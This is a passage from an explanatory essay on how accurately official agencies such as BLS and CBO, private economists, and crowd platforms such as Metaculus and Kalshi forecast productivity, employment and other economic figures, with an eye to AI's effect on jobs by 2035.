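Economists responded to Lucas by building models with explicit expectations, and many central banks now use them. In their VoxEU column, Hendry and Mizon argue that these models also fail after an unexpected location shift, because the people in them form expectations as if the probabilities of different outcomes were constant. Someone who expects a coin to land heads half the time will be wrong if somebody has swapped it for one that lands heads 60% of the time. Hendry and Mizon also show with artificial data that very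 different changes in an economy's underlying relationships can produce almost the same fall and recovery in output. Working out which relationship has changed may take years.

### Recognizing the productivity shifts

Edge and colleagues collected the estimates of long-run productivity growth that forecasters published at the time. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, estimated 2.8% in 1970, then lowered its estimate to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. The Council took about five years after the 1974 break to recognize the full slowdown.

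Productivity growth picked up again in the mid-1990s. The Council, CBO and the private economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) were all slow to see it.

| Start of year | CBO | Council of Economic Advisers | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1998 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
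| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2002 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

CBO moved first, raising its productivity estimate by half a point between 1995 and early 1999, while the private forecasters raised theirs by a tenth of a point. By 2001 CBO had also raised its estimate the most, and it had to make the largest cut a year later, after a recession. The levels of the estimates aren't strictly comparable, because the forecasters may have had slightly different measures of productivity in mind.

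Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces these estimates very well. Each year, the forecaster moves the trend estimate a fixed share of the way toward the latest growth figure. Their preferred share is 11.5%, and they also consider 8% and 22%. If growth shifted once and stayed at its new rate, the estimate would move 34% of the way to that rate in five years with the 8% share, and 71% with the 22% share. A few unusually weak or strong years could speed up the adjustment.

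Slow updating of this kind is the best possible rule if the trend drifts a little each year and large random swings hide the drift. It is less suitable for a trend that stays constant for twenty years and then jumps.

Statistical proof can take even longer. Edge and colleagues tested for a single break in US productivity growth using data from 1948 to about 2003. For businesses outside farming, the p-value was about 10%, so they still couldn't reject the hypothesis of no break at the conventional 5% level.

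### Delays inside the agencies

One well-documented institutional cause of delay is that the first data are incomplete and statisticians later revise them. Edge and colleagues found that revisions were especially large in the late 1990s and strongly affected what forecasters believed. Robert Gordon, a leading scholar of productivity, raised his estimate of trend productivity growth from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000, partly because the government had changed its methods for the national accounts. A forecaster who sees one surprising figure has to judge whether it reflects a real change or poor measurement before deciding whether to revise the projection.

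The publication schedule adds some delay. BLS issues new projections once a year to account for new data and research. For the 2023–33 round, Machovec and colleagues relied on what BLS knew in June 2024. If BLS finishes its research each June and publishes in August, the evidence behind its latest projections is 14 months old when the next ones appear. That delay matters for a technology moving as quickly as AI, but it is short compared with the years economists took to recognize the productivity shifts.

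BLS waits for convincing evidence before it adjusts its projections for a new technology, which probably causes a longer delay. Machovec and colleagues acknowledge that the agency's methods are "not designed to capture extremely rapid technological change". But waiting also prevents false alarms. For example, after BLS decided not to adjust for self-driving trucks, the number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

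The full-employment assumption is a different problem because new data may never correct it. Suppose automation permanently left 5% of the workforce without jobs. If they stopped looking for work, participation rates would fall and BLS would gradually lower its labor force projections. If they kept looking, they would still count in the labor force, and BLS would project jobs for nearly all of them unless it raised its estimate of the unemployment rate at full employment.

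A neutral agency may also avoid bold revisions because a false alarm would harm it more than a late response. A student who gave up on a career after a mistaken projection of collapse would have good reason to complain, and politicians could accuse the agency of taking sides. If a false alarm were three times as harmful as a missed break, the agency should act only when it thought a break was more than 75% likely. This is conjecture, however. BLS attributes its caution to the uncertainty of the evidence and the slow spread of past technologies, and those reasons may fully explain it.

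### Private forecasters are slow too

*Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2010) measures how quickly professional forecasters respond to news. It compares each revision to the SPF's average inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010 with the error that remained. If forecasters used all new information immediately, revisions would not predict later errors. If they responded only partly, inflation would tend to be above the forecast after an upward revision and below it after a downward one.

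Forecasters revised their predictions too little. For each point by which the average forecast rose, inflation came in another 1.23 points above the new forecast, on average. If forecasters raised their prediction from 2% to 3%, for example, inflation would average 4.23%, so they would have made 1/2.23, or about 45%, of the revision they needed. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 80%.

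Coibion and Gorodnichenko offer two interpretations. Forecasters may update only occasionally, in which case the result implies an update every six to seven months. Or they may update continuously but give new data limited weight because the data are noisy. In either case, if they close 45% of the gap each quarter, they close about 91% of it in a year. The productivity shifts were recognized much more slowly, but these forecasts covered inflation over the next year, and forecasters soon found out when they were wrong.

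Concern for reputation could produce the same pattern. Private forecasters sell their clients a story about the economy, and they may not want to change it every quarter. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that a forecaster who knew everything but disliked large revisions would generate the same relationship between revisions and errors. But they find similar results for consumers and for inflation expectations in financial markets, so they doubt that reputation is the main cause.

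An average forecast can respond slowly even if every forecaster makes the best use of the information they have. The economist Jeff Fuhrer therefore looked at individual answers in the SPF, its European counterpart and a survey of American consumers. He found that individuals also underreacted significantly to new information, which suggests their forecasts could have been more accurate given what they already knew.

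How quickly forecasters update depends on what is happening in the economy. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that forecasters became more responsive during the volatile 1970s and early 1980s, then less so over the calmer decades that followed. Forecasters also responded faster a few quarters into a recession, and almost without delay after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which everyone immediately knew were important. No single event marks a change in productivity growth, which may be partly why economists inside and outside government took years to recognize the last two changes.

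## How accurate have official projections been?

BLS reviews its old projections once the data for the final year are in. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2004–14 compares projected employment growth of 13.0% with actual growth of 3.4%, an overestimate of 9.6 percentage points. For 2014–24, BLS projected growth of 6.5%, which was 6.4 points below the actual 12.9%.

The average absolute error is 8.0 points. A forecast of no growth would have been barely worse, missing by 3.4 points in one decade and 12.9 in the other, or 8.2 on average. Two decades are a tiny sample, but they give no reason to treat the total as precise.

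CBO's method of turning past errors into a range also gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in the BLS projection for 2035. The root mean square of the two errors is 8.2 points, which puts the range around BLS's projected 3.5% growth at a fall of 4.7% to a rise of 11.7%. The 4% fall that Metaculus forecasters expect and the 10.9% growth of the past decade both lie just inside that range. If the Metaculus forecast were exactly right, BLS's error would be smaller than its error for 2004–14.

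### Recession and recovery

BLS attributes the 2004–14 error to the 2007–09 recession. It had assumed full employment in 2014, but employment and the unemployment rate still hadn't recovered by then. This explanation is convincing, although a small part of the gap may come from changes in what BLS counts. It stopped estimating secondary jobs in 2008 and dropped unpaid family workers in 2014, and both changes would make growth over the decade look slower.

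The business cycle can't fully explain the error in the 2014–24 projection. BLS points to the recovery and expansion that followed the recession, and later the pandemic, but it had assumed full employment in 2024, so its projection already included a recovery from the weak labor market of 2014. For employment to end up so much higher, the labor force must have grown more than BLS expected, or unemployment must have fallen below the rate BLS considered sustainable, and probably both happened. Either way, some of the error came from the inputs to the projection.

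Assuming that the economy would return to full employment did help in that decade. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 compares the agency's projection of wage and salary jobs outside agriculture with a naive model, a straight line through the previous ten years of data. BLS's projection was 9.4 million jobs too low, an error of 6.0%. The straight line was 20.6 million too low, an error of 13.0%, because it extended the weak growth of the recession years into the next decade.

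BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* explains that the agency didn't evaluate its 2010–20 projections because of the pandemic's effect on the 2020 data. Leaving out such an unusual year is reasonable if the purpose is to check the method. But people who relied on those projections still faced the 2020 economy, and a record that omits such years will understate how far a projection can be from the outcome.

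### Why "the right direction" is an easy test

BLS also counts how often it correctly projected growth or decline. It was right for 82% of individual occupations in 2004–14. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2012–22 found that the agency was right for 77% of broad occupational groups. That share was 86% in 2014–24.

These scores sound better than they are, because most occupations grow in most decades. BLS sorts occupations into 22 major groups, such as management, sales and production, and only four of them shrank between 2014 and 2024. Someone who guessed that every group would grow would have been right about 18 of the 22 (82%), one fewer than the 19 (86%) that BLS got right.

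BLS correctly projected whether employment would grow or shrink in 11 of 16 major sectors, or 69%. It expected utilities, information, manufacturing and the federal government to lose jobs, but all four grew. It expected mining to grow slightly, but mining shrank. Mining seems to have been the only one of the 16 sectors that lost jobs, so predicting growth in every sector would have been right for 15 of them.

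A projection can also get the direction of change right but the size badly wrong. BLS projected that transportation and warehousing would grow to 4.8 million jobs in 2024, but the actual number was 6.7 million. Its projection for health care was much closer, at 21.9 million jobs compared with an actual 22.5 million.

For 2004–14, BLS reported how well it did on a harder test, identifying the occupations that would grow faster than the economy as a whole. It was right 58% of the time. If about half of all occupations grow faster than average, a coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

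### The mix of jobs

BLS tests the mix of jobs separately from the total, by comparing each occupation's projected share of all jobs with its actual share.

Suppose three groups of occupations are projected to have 50%, 30% and 20% of an economy's jobs, and their actual shares turn out to be 45%, 30% and 25%. The absolute differences are 5, 0 and 5 percentage points, which add up to 10. Moving 5% of all jobs from the first group to the third would make the projection match, so the share of jobs in the wrong group is half the sum. The score depends only on shares, so it would be the same if the economy had twice as many jobs as projected.

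BLS compares its score with that of a naive model in which every occupation keeps the share of employment it had at the start. It uses this benchmark because it knows of no comparable occupational projections that aren't based on its own.

| Sum of errors in shares (percentage points) | BLS | Naive model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 major groups, 2004–14 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 44% |
| 22 major groups, 2014–24 | 9.6 | 11.5 | 17% |
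| Detailed occupations, 2004–14 | 13.6 | 15.6 | 13% |
| Detailed occupations, 2014–24 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 7% |

BLS beat the naive model every time. Its error of 9.6 for 2014–24 means it put about 4.8% of jobs, or roughly 8 million, in the wrong major group, compared with nearly 10 million for the naive model.

BLS's advantage over the naive model was small for detailed occupations, where readers probably need it most. A student wants to know about paralegals or claims adjusters rather than "legal occupations". For detailed occupations, the improvement was only 13% in one decade and 7% in the other, and BLS came closer than the naive model for 58% of them in both periods.

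Accuracy on the mix of occupations seems to be separate from accuracy on total employment. BLS's projection of total employment was further off for 2004–14 than for 2014–24, but its projected occupational shares were more accurate. The comparison is rough because the official list of occupations changed. For 2004–14, 81 of the 840 occupations had no match and were left out, while for 2014–24 BLS converted every occupation.

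In the 2014–24 results, BLS did best on some long-running changes. It was off by 0.29 points on the share of production workers, compared with 0.84 for the naive model, and by 0.04 points on healthcare practitioners, compared with 0.55. It did worst on management, missing that share by 2.17 points, slightly more than if it had assumed no change. Management, sales and office work accounted for more than half of the total error.

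### Would extending past trends have done as well?

Assuming constant shares is a fairly weak benchmark. If an occupation's share of employment has been falling for thirty years, an obvious guess is that it will keep falling, and that guess doesn't require an input-output model.

The economist Maxim Massenkoff made this tougher comparison in *How Predictable Is Job Destruction?*, a 2025 working paper about the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*. This BLS career guide describes the prospects for each occupation. The government first published it in 1946 to help returning Second World War veterans choose a career. Massenkoff collected the outlooks from the 1940s to the 1990s and checked what happened to each occupation afterwards.

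The outlooks were a good guide to relative growth. According to The Indicator from Planet Money's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), a podcast episode in which Massenkoff discussed the results, the third of occupations with the best outlook grew by 57% over the next two decades. The third with the worst outlook grew by 12%. That works out at about 2.3% a year against 0.6%, which is a large difference to somebody planning a forty-year career. (Even the occupations with the worst outlook grew on average, so a guess of "growth" would have done well here too.)

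Much of this predictive power came from trends that were already visible. Massenkoff found that extending an occupation's recent growth would have worked nearly as well, though the handbook "wins out a little bit". A report on AI and the labor market from Anthropic, the AI company where Massenkoff now works, describes the finding less favorably: the government's occupational forecasts were correct about direction but added little value beyond a straight-line extrapolation.

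The two descriptions are compatible, and both make it harder to use the handbook's record as evidence about AI. BLS analysts do more than extend trends. In the 1950s, for example, they expected highway construction to unearth artifacts and create work for archaeologists. But if the handbook was accurate mostly because trends continued, its record mainly shows that occupational trends used to persist. It gives much less information about how accurate BLS would be if those trends changed.

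### Adding an outside measure of automation

Enghin Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tested whether outside research could improve the BLS projections. *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020) compared projected and actual growth in the workforce shares of about 100 groups of occupations.

The BLS projections accounted for 25.6% of the variation in occupations' growth between 2010 and 2019, and 16.3% in the 2000s. These are R² values, which would be 100% if all the occupations lay exactly on a straight line relating projected to actual growth, and 0% if the projections were no help. An R² of 25.6% means that the typical error was only about 14% smaller than from assuming that every occupation would grow at the average rate. For the 2000s, it was about 9% smaller.

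However, BLS was about right on the size of the differences between occupations. When it projected that one occupation's share would grow 10 points more than another's, the actual difference averaged 10.8 points in 2010–19 and 9.4 points in the 2000s. Both estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that the agency's caution about new technology didn't make its projected differences far too small overall, even though it missed badly on particular occupations, such as telemarketers.

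Atalay then added an index of automation risk by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. With advice from machine-learning experts, Frey and Osborne had labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then used the characteristics that separated the two groups to estimate a probability of automation for 702 occupations. Jobs that require originality, persuasion or care for other people had a relatively low estimated risk.

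On its own, the index explained 18.5% of the variation in 2010–19, less than the 25.6% explained by the BLS projections. The two overlapped only partly, so together they explained 33.9%. Among occupations with the same BLS projection, those with a 90% probability of automation grew about 13 percentage points less over the nine years than those with a 10% probability.

Atalay used this relationship to adjust the BLS projections for 2019–29. BLS expected financial clerks and supervisors of sales workers to shrink as shares of employment at similar rates. Frey and Osborne considered the clerks far more likely to be automated, so in the adjusted projection the clerks' share shrinks by 12% more than the supervisors'.

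This is good evidence that BLS had left useful information out of its projections. The effect of the index is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The result is weaker evidence that BLS could have done better at the time, because Atalay chose the weights for combining the two sources after seeing how the decade turned out, and they may not suit the next decade. A forecaster in 2010 would also have had to pick the right index from several sensible measures that economists had published of how easily jobs could move abroad. An average of two of these measures captured only 6.5% of the variation. An agency that added every plausible academic index to its projections might well have made them worse.

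### CBO and its competitors

CBO is easier to judge than BLS because other forecasters predict the same things. CBO regularly compares its economic forecasts with those of the Administration (the president's economic team) and the Blue Chip average of private forecasts. Its 2025 update also included the SPF.

The table shows the results CBO published in 2023 for five-year forecasts. Each cell gives the average error in percentage points, followed by the root mean square error in parentheses. A positive average means the forecasts were too high. The figures for growth and unemployment cover forecasts made from 1979 to 2018, and the others start in 1983.

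| Five-year forecast | CBO | Administration | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of real GDP | 0.2 (1.1) | 0.5 (1.2) | 0.1 (1.0) |
| Unemployment rate | −0.1 (1.1) | −0.3 (1.2) | −0.2 (1.1) |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.2 (0.6) | 0.1 (0.7) | 0.3 (0.8) |
| Interest rate on 3-month Treasury bills | 1.2 (1.6) | 0.8 (1.6) | 1.3 (1.7) |

CBO was roughly as accurate as the private forecasters and a little more accurate than the Administration. The Administration's growth forecasts were the most optimistic, by half a percentage point a year on average. This may be because a president's economists usually assume that Congress will adopt the president's policies and that the policies will work.

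The errors look small because they are annual averages. An error of 1.1 points a year adds up to about 5.5% of GDP after five years. CBO's two-year growth forecasts have a slightly larger root mean square error, 1.3 points, but that adds up to only 2.6% of GDP over two years. Over a longer period, a recession and the recovery partly cancel out, which makes average growth easier to predict even though the level of output is harder to predict.

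CBO also checks its budget projections. For fiscal year 2025, CBO (2026) found that its June 2024 baseline, after updates, was 6% too low on revenue and 2% too low on spending. Its average errors for a budget year have been 6% and 3%, so these errors were typical. Of the $334 billion error in revenue, $118 billion came from customs duties, which rose when President Trump increased tariffs in 2025. CBO's projections must take existing policy as given, so they could not include that increase, but this rule explains the other $216 billion less well.

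CBO attributes the large errors it shared with the Administration and private forecasters to turning points in the business cycle, changes in productivity trends, swings in oil prices, the pandemic and later revisions to the data. All the forecasters also failed to foresee the long fall in interest rates and the slow decline in workers' share of national income. On average, CBO's five-year forecasts of wage and salary growth were too high by 0.9 percentage points a year, and the Administration's by 1.0.

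The interest-rate errors resemble those that follow a location shift, and consulting another forecast would have helped very little. The average of the three Treasury bill forecasts was still 1.1 percentage points too high, because all three erred in the same direction.

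## How are crowd forecasts made, and how accurate are they in ordinary times?

Crowd forecasts use the same arithmetic as the average of the three Treasury bill forecasts. Averaging cancels the mistakes that people make separately but keeps the ones they share, so a crowd's accuracy depends on how its members differ as well as how many there are.

### Separate and shared errors

Suppose the economy grows by 2%, and three forecasters predicted 1%, 2.2% and 2.8%. Their errors of −1, +0.2 and +0.8 points cancel out, so the average forecast is 2%. If all three had relied on a report that overstated growth, and it raised each forecast by 1 point, they would have predicted 2%, 3.2% and 3.8%, for an average of 3%. Adding a thousand more forecasters who relied on the same report wouldn't bring that average any closer to 2%.

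Even then, the average does better than its typical member. For any group of forecasts,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

In the second case this is 1 = 1.56 − 0.56. The variance can't be negative, so by this measure a crowd can't do worse than its members do on average. Beating the average member is therefore weak evidence of skill. Comparing the crowd with a different method is more informative.

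Most real crowds have both kinds of error. If each person's error has a standard deviation of s, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Only the second term shrinks as the crowd grows. The table shows the typical error of the average forecast, in percentage points, when each forecaster's typical error is 2 points.

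| Forecasters | No correlation | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.20 | 1.55 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 1.42 |

With a correlation of 0.5, even an infinitely large crowd has a typical error of 1.41 points, the same as two independent forecasters.

Averaging can also waste information when people know different things. Suppose an event normally has a 10% chance of happening, and two analysts each find a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 30%. Their average is 30%, but someone who had both pieces of evidence, and knew they were independent, would estimate 62%.

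Some methods of combining forecasts try to recover this lost information by moving the average further from the usual rate. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) compared one of these methods with a simple average in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The method did better on forecasts five and ten years ahead, but the simple average did slightly better at 25 years. They suggest that forecasters have little special knowledge about events so far away, so their disagreements are mostly random error, which averaging removes well.

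### Why a market price can differ from a probability

Every Kalshi contract is between two traders, one betting that an event will happen and the other that it won't. The exchange takes no position. Prices for contracts with different thresholds together give a whole probability distribution. In July 2025, for example, a contract on the Federal Reserve's interest rate being above 4% in December last traded at 40 cents, and a contract on a rate above 4.25% last traded at 22 cents. Diercks and colleagues read the difference as an 18% chance of a rate between 4% and 4.25%.

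That reading assumes that prices are probabilities, but trading costs are one of several things that can make prices differ from probabilities. If the fee for buying a contract is 2 cents, a trader who believes the chance is 31% has no reason to correct a price of 30 cents. The type of fee matters too. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* models a market where the price would equal the true probability if there were no fees. In that model, a fee on winnings generally makes the two differ, while an equal trading fee on both sides does not.

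Few people trade contracts on very unlikely outcomes, so the last price may be out of date. It also cannot fall below Kalshi's minimum of 1 cent. Diercks and colleagues also tried using the midpoint between current offers to buy and sell, but this made the forecasts less reliable, probably because those offers were far apart for unlikely outcomes.

Some traders also seem to like long shots. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices were informative and grew more accurate as markets neared their close. But cheap contracts won far less often than their buyers needed to break even after fees. Buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost very heavily on average, while some of the more expensive contracts earned small profits.

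Other traders may be buying insurance. Someone who expects to lose their job in a recession might pay 35 cents for a contract that pays $1 if one occurs, even if the chance of a recession is only 30%. Diercks and colleagues found some evidence of this in Kalshi's prices, which slightly overstated the chances of high inflation and high unemployment.

For a question about 2035, the main difficulty may be that traders must wait years to be paid. A trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay no more than 70 cents for a contract that is certain to pay $1 in nine years. A price of 70 cents could therefore mean anything from a 70% chance to near certainty. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) estimates the discount factor from markets whose outcome is almost certain and divides other prices by it. With a factor of 0.7, a price of 35 cents would become a probability of 50%. An exchange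 could remove much of the problem by paying interest on traders' stakes.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compares prices with outcomes on Kalshi and Polymarket, another large prediction market. Long before an event, prices in every subject area tended to be too close to 50%, so favorites were underpriced and long shots overpriced. Political prices had this bias at nearly every length of time before the outcome. By the paper's estimate, a political contract trading at 70 cents one week before the outcome had about an 83% chance of paying out.

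These distortions can push prices in opposite directions. The long wait lowers what people will pay for any contract, while a taste for long shots raises the price of unlikely ones. Even in a busy market on 2035 employment, prices would need some correction before anyone could read them as probabilities, and there is little past data for working out that correction.

### How platforms combine forecasts

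Metaculus avoids most of these problems because nobody has to buy anything. It illustrates its method with three forecasters. Alex gives an event 80% and Bailey gives it 60%, so the median is 70%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, and the median drops to 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, leaving a median of 50%. If Cedar had said 1% instead of 20%, the median would still have dropped only to 60%, so one extreme forecast can't move a large crowd's median much.

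The example leaves out the extra weight for recent forecasts. Metaculus numbers the current forecasts from oldest to newest and gives number n a weight proportional to e^√n. If 61 people have forecast, the ten newest forecasts have slightly more than half of the total weight. This lets the median respond quickly to news, but it also lets a few recent forecasts move it.

Another approach gives more weight to people with better records. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock helped lead the best-known experiment of this kind, the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. Its researchers recruited thousands of volunteers, scored them on questions about world events, and each year named the top 2% "superforecasters". They put the superforecasters in small teams to share information and challenge one another. When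 combining forecasts, the researchers gave more weight to people who had been accurate and who updated often, then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%.

A forecaster can get into the top 2% by luck, so selection only helps if skill persists. Metaculus says skill does persist, and it requires its Pro Forecasters to have top scores on at least 75 resolved questions. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) listed choosing the right people among the ways researchers had improved accuracy. He also said that forecasting tournaments were still at an early stage as a scientific method.

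Weighting forecasts by users' past records did little to improve Metaculus's accuracy. For several years the site calculated a second aggregate, which used a statistical model to adjust and weight each user's forecasts. On questions that resolved in 2021, this aggregate had a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary median. The gain may have been small because the median already reduces the influence of bad forecasts. Metaculus retired the model in November 2024.

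### Markets against economists

The fairest tests of prediction markets use official statistics, because economists forecast the same numbers and the actual figures are soon published. Gürkaynak and Wolfers (2007) carried out an early test in *Macroeconomic Derivatives*, using a market that Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank opened in October 2002, where investors could bet on upcoming economic data. A typical contract paid $1 if the published figure fell in a certain range.

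The banks held an auction, usually lasting an hour, on the morning of each release. The stakes went into a pool that the winners shared, as in horse-race betting, so a bet on one range could go ahead even if nobody wanted to take the opposite side. In one example, the market forecast for the rise in retail sales excluding cars in April 2005 was 0.72%, and economists expected 0.5%. The published figure was 1.07%.

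Gürkaynak and Wolfers compared the market with the average of about 30 economists on 153 releases up to July 2005. They divided the errors in each series by a measure of their usual size so they could pool jobs data with retail sales. The average absolute error was 0.680 for the market and 0.719 for the economists. The market was more accurate in all four series, but the overall difference of about 5% was not statistically significant.

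The market also had later information. The economists' survey came out on the Friday before a release, while traders could bet until the morning of the release. Gürkaynak and Wolfers tried to account for this by including changes in stock and bond prices between the two, and their main conclusions barely changed. That is reassuring, though stock and bond prices only roughly reflect news about, say, retail sales.

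Diercks and colleagues ran a similar test on Kalshi, using releases since 2022. Their benchmark was the consensus of economists that the financial data company Bloomberg collects shortly before each release. The table compares the average absolute errors in the two studies, with the mean of the market's distribution as its forecast.

| Data release | Market | Error compared with economists |
|---|---|---|
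| Jobs outside farming | Economic derivatives | 3% smaller |
| Business confidence | Economic derivatives | 15% smaller |
| Retail sales excluding cars | Economic derivatives | 5% smaller |
| New unemployment claims | Economic derivatives | 3% smaller |
| Consumer price inflation | Kalshi | 15% smaller |
| Inflation excluding food and energy | Kalshi | No difference |
| Unemployment rate | Kalshi | 7% larger |

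Kalshi's result for unemployment depends on whether the mean or the median of its distribution is used as the forecast. With the median, Kalshi's error was 2% smaller than the economists'. The differences are tiny in percentage points, with errors of 0.107 for Kalshi's median, 0.109 for the economists and 0.117 for Kalshi's mean.

Kalshi seems to have forecast inflation and unemployment about as accurately as the economists did. Diercks and colleagues describe its inflation forecasts as a statistically significant improvement, but only three of their 18 comparisons for inflation and unemployment favored Kalshi at the 10% level or better. If there were no real differences, chance alone would produce about two significant results, in one direction or the other.

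Kalshi's record on interest rates looks more impressive. The outcome its traders considered most likely on the day before each Federal Reserve meeting since 2022 was the one that happened, though most of these decisions were easy to predict by then. Kalshi's advantage over the older market in interest-rate futures came from one meeting, in September 2024, when its traders correctly favored a half-point cut over a quarter-point cut. About 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi was roughly as accurate as the professional forecasters in a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey.

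### Scores from the people who sell forecasts

Much of the evidence on platforms and superforecasters comes from people with a financial interest in the results. Metaculus sells forecasting services, and Tetlock co-founded Good Judgment Inc, which sells superforecasters' predictions. Metaculus cites Tetlock's research as showing that combined forecasts beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. A buyer would want independent confirmation of this result.

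Metaculus publishes its track record, so outsiders can check it. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, an independent analysis, calculated a Brier score of 0.127 for the community's forecasts, averaged over the whole time each question was open. The weighted model scored 0.122. Both scores are worse than the company's figures for 2021, although the questions were different.

A score of 0.127 is hard to judge without knowing how many of the events happened. If 15% of them did, answering 15% to every question would score 0.1275. If half of them did, 0.127 would be an excellent score. Metaculus also reports that its forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen roughly 70% of the time. But answering 15% to every question would also be perfectly calibrated if 15% of the events happened, so calibration alone doesn't prove that a crowd can tell likely events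 from unlikely ones.

### Ten years ahead

The tests comparing crowds with economists cover forecasts made hours to months before the outcome. Most of the questions platforms have scored also resolved within a year or so. Metaculus warns that questions on its labor hub run longer than its average question and that past performance doesn't guarantee future results. Metaculus opened in 2015, so very few of its ten-year forecasts can have come due.

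Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that many older forecasts were too vague to be judged right or wrong. Even precise forecasts can become impossible to check if an agency stops collecting the data. Metaculus has tried to prevent this by specifying that it will convert any new occupational categories back to those of 2025.

The study by Tetlock and colleagues is a rare exception. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked groups of specialists and other well-informed people to estimate the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The first group had 13 forecasters, and the second had 34 and also forecast changes to national borders. The last outcomes became known in 2022.

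The table gives their average Brier scores, where lower is better. "No change" means giving every event a 0% chance. "Known frequency" means giving every event a chance equal to the percentage of events in the set that eventually happened, which nobody could have known at the time.

| Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: forecasters | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
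| Nuclear status: no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear status: known frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Borders: known frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The forecasters, scored individually, beat both rules at 10 and 25 years. Averaging their forecasts improved accuracy further, most of all at 25 years. Specialists did better than the others on nuclear weapons but not on borders. So people can forecast at least some subjects ten years ahead.

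Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge, though, that these were easy subjects. They deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. Anyone who recognized those three as the main risks would have scored well. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, an article about the same data, concludes that the high scores probably reflect a mixture of easy questions and unusually good forecasters. One of the study's four authors works for Good Judgment Inc.

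Total employment in 2035 is harder to forecast in at least one respect. Forecasters have to predict the size of a change, and their main reason for expecting one is a technology that had barely entered most workplaces ten years ago. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of past rates when they forecast macroeconomic indicators one to five years ahead. Economists' surveys have a longer history, but the SPF's long-run productivity estimates were as slow as the government's to reflect the acceleration of the 1990s.

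### Do crowds just repeat the official numbers?

If crowds copied the agencies, their forecasts would be little use for checking a baseline. There is clearly some overlap. In 2025, Kalshi's average forecast of GDP growth stayed very close to the New York Fed survey's, and economists in such surveys use much of the same data as CBO.

The older derivatives market gives a better idea of what traders add. Gürkaynak and Wolfers estimated how much weight the market's forecast and the economists' survey forecast should each have in predicting the published figure. The market's weight was 1.25 (standard error 0.29), while the economists' was −0.24 (standard error 0.30), which is not distinguishable from zero. The survey therefore added no useful information to the market's forecast. Traders could read the survey before they bet, and they seem to have absorbed its information and improved on it slightly.

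Kalshi's traders also differed from economists about extreme outcomes. For much of 2025 they saw a higher chance of inflation above 4%, and of a fall in GDP, than the surveys implied. The traders may have been making independent judgements about the effects of tariffs. But they would produce the same pattern if they liked betting on long shots or wanted insurance, as Diercks and colleagues partly acknowledge.

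On AI and jobs, Metaculus forecasters expect employment to fall while BLS projects that it will rise, so they plainly aren't copying BLS. They do use official figures as a starting point. One forecaster said they set their 2027 estimate slightly below the existing employment trend. Metaculus treats the BLS projection as a rough guide to what would happen with little or no AI, and it will use BLS data to score the occupational forecasts.

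The forecasters are probably much less independent of one another. Metaculus hides the community's forecast when a question opens so that the first few entries don't influence everyone else, but later forecasters can see it. *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard* describes one score that measures accuracy against chance, and anyone who copies a good crowd will do well on it. A forecaster on the labor hub reported basing their 2030 and 2035 figures on a weighted average of the tournament's main employment questions.

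They have also all read about the same AI systems, and may all overestimate, or all underestimate, how quickly employers will adopt them. Nobody has measured the correlation between their errors on ten-year employment questions, because that would require many such questions with known answers. If the correlation is 0.5, averaging the forecasts of the 61 people who have forecast employment in 2035 reduces error about as much as averaging those of two independent forecasters.

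## Who did better in the shocks of 2008 to 2022?

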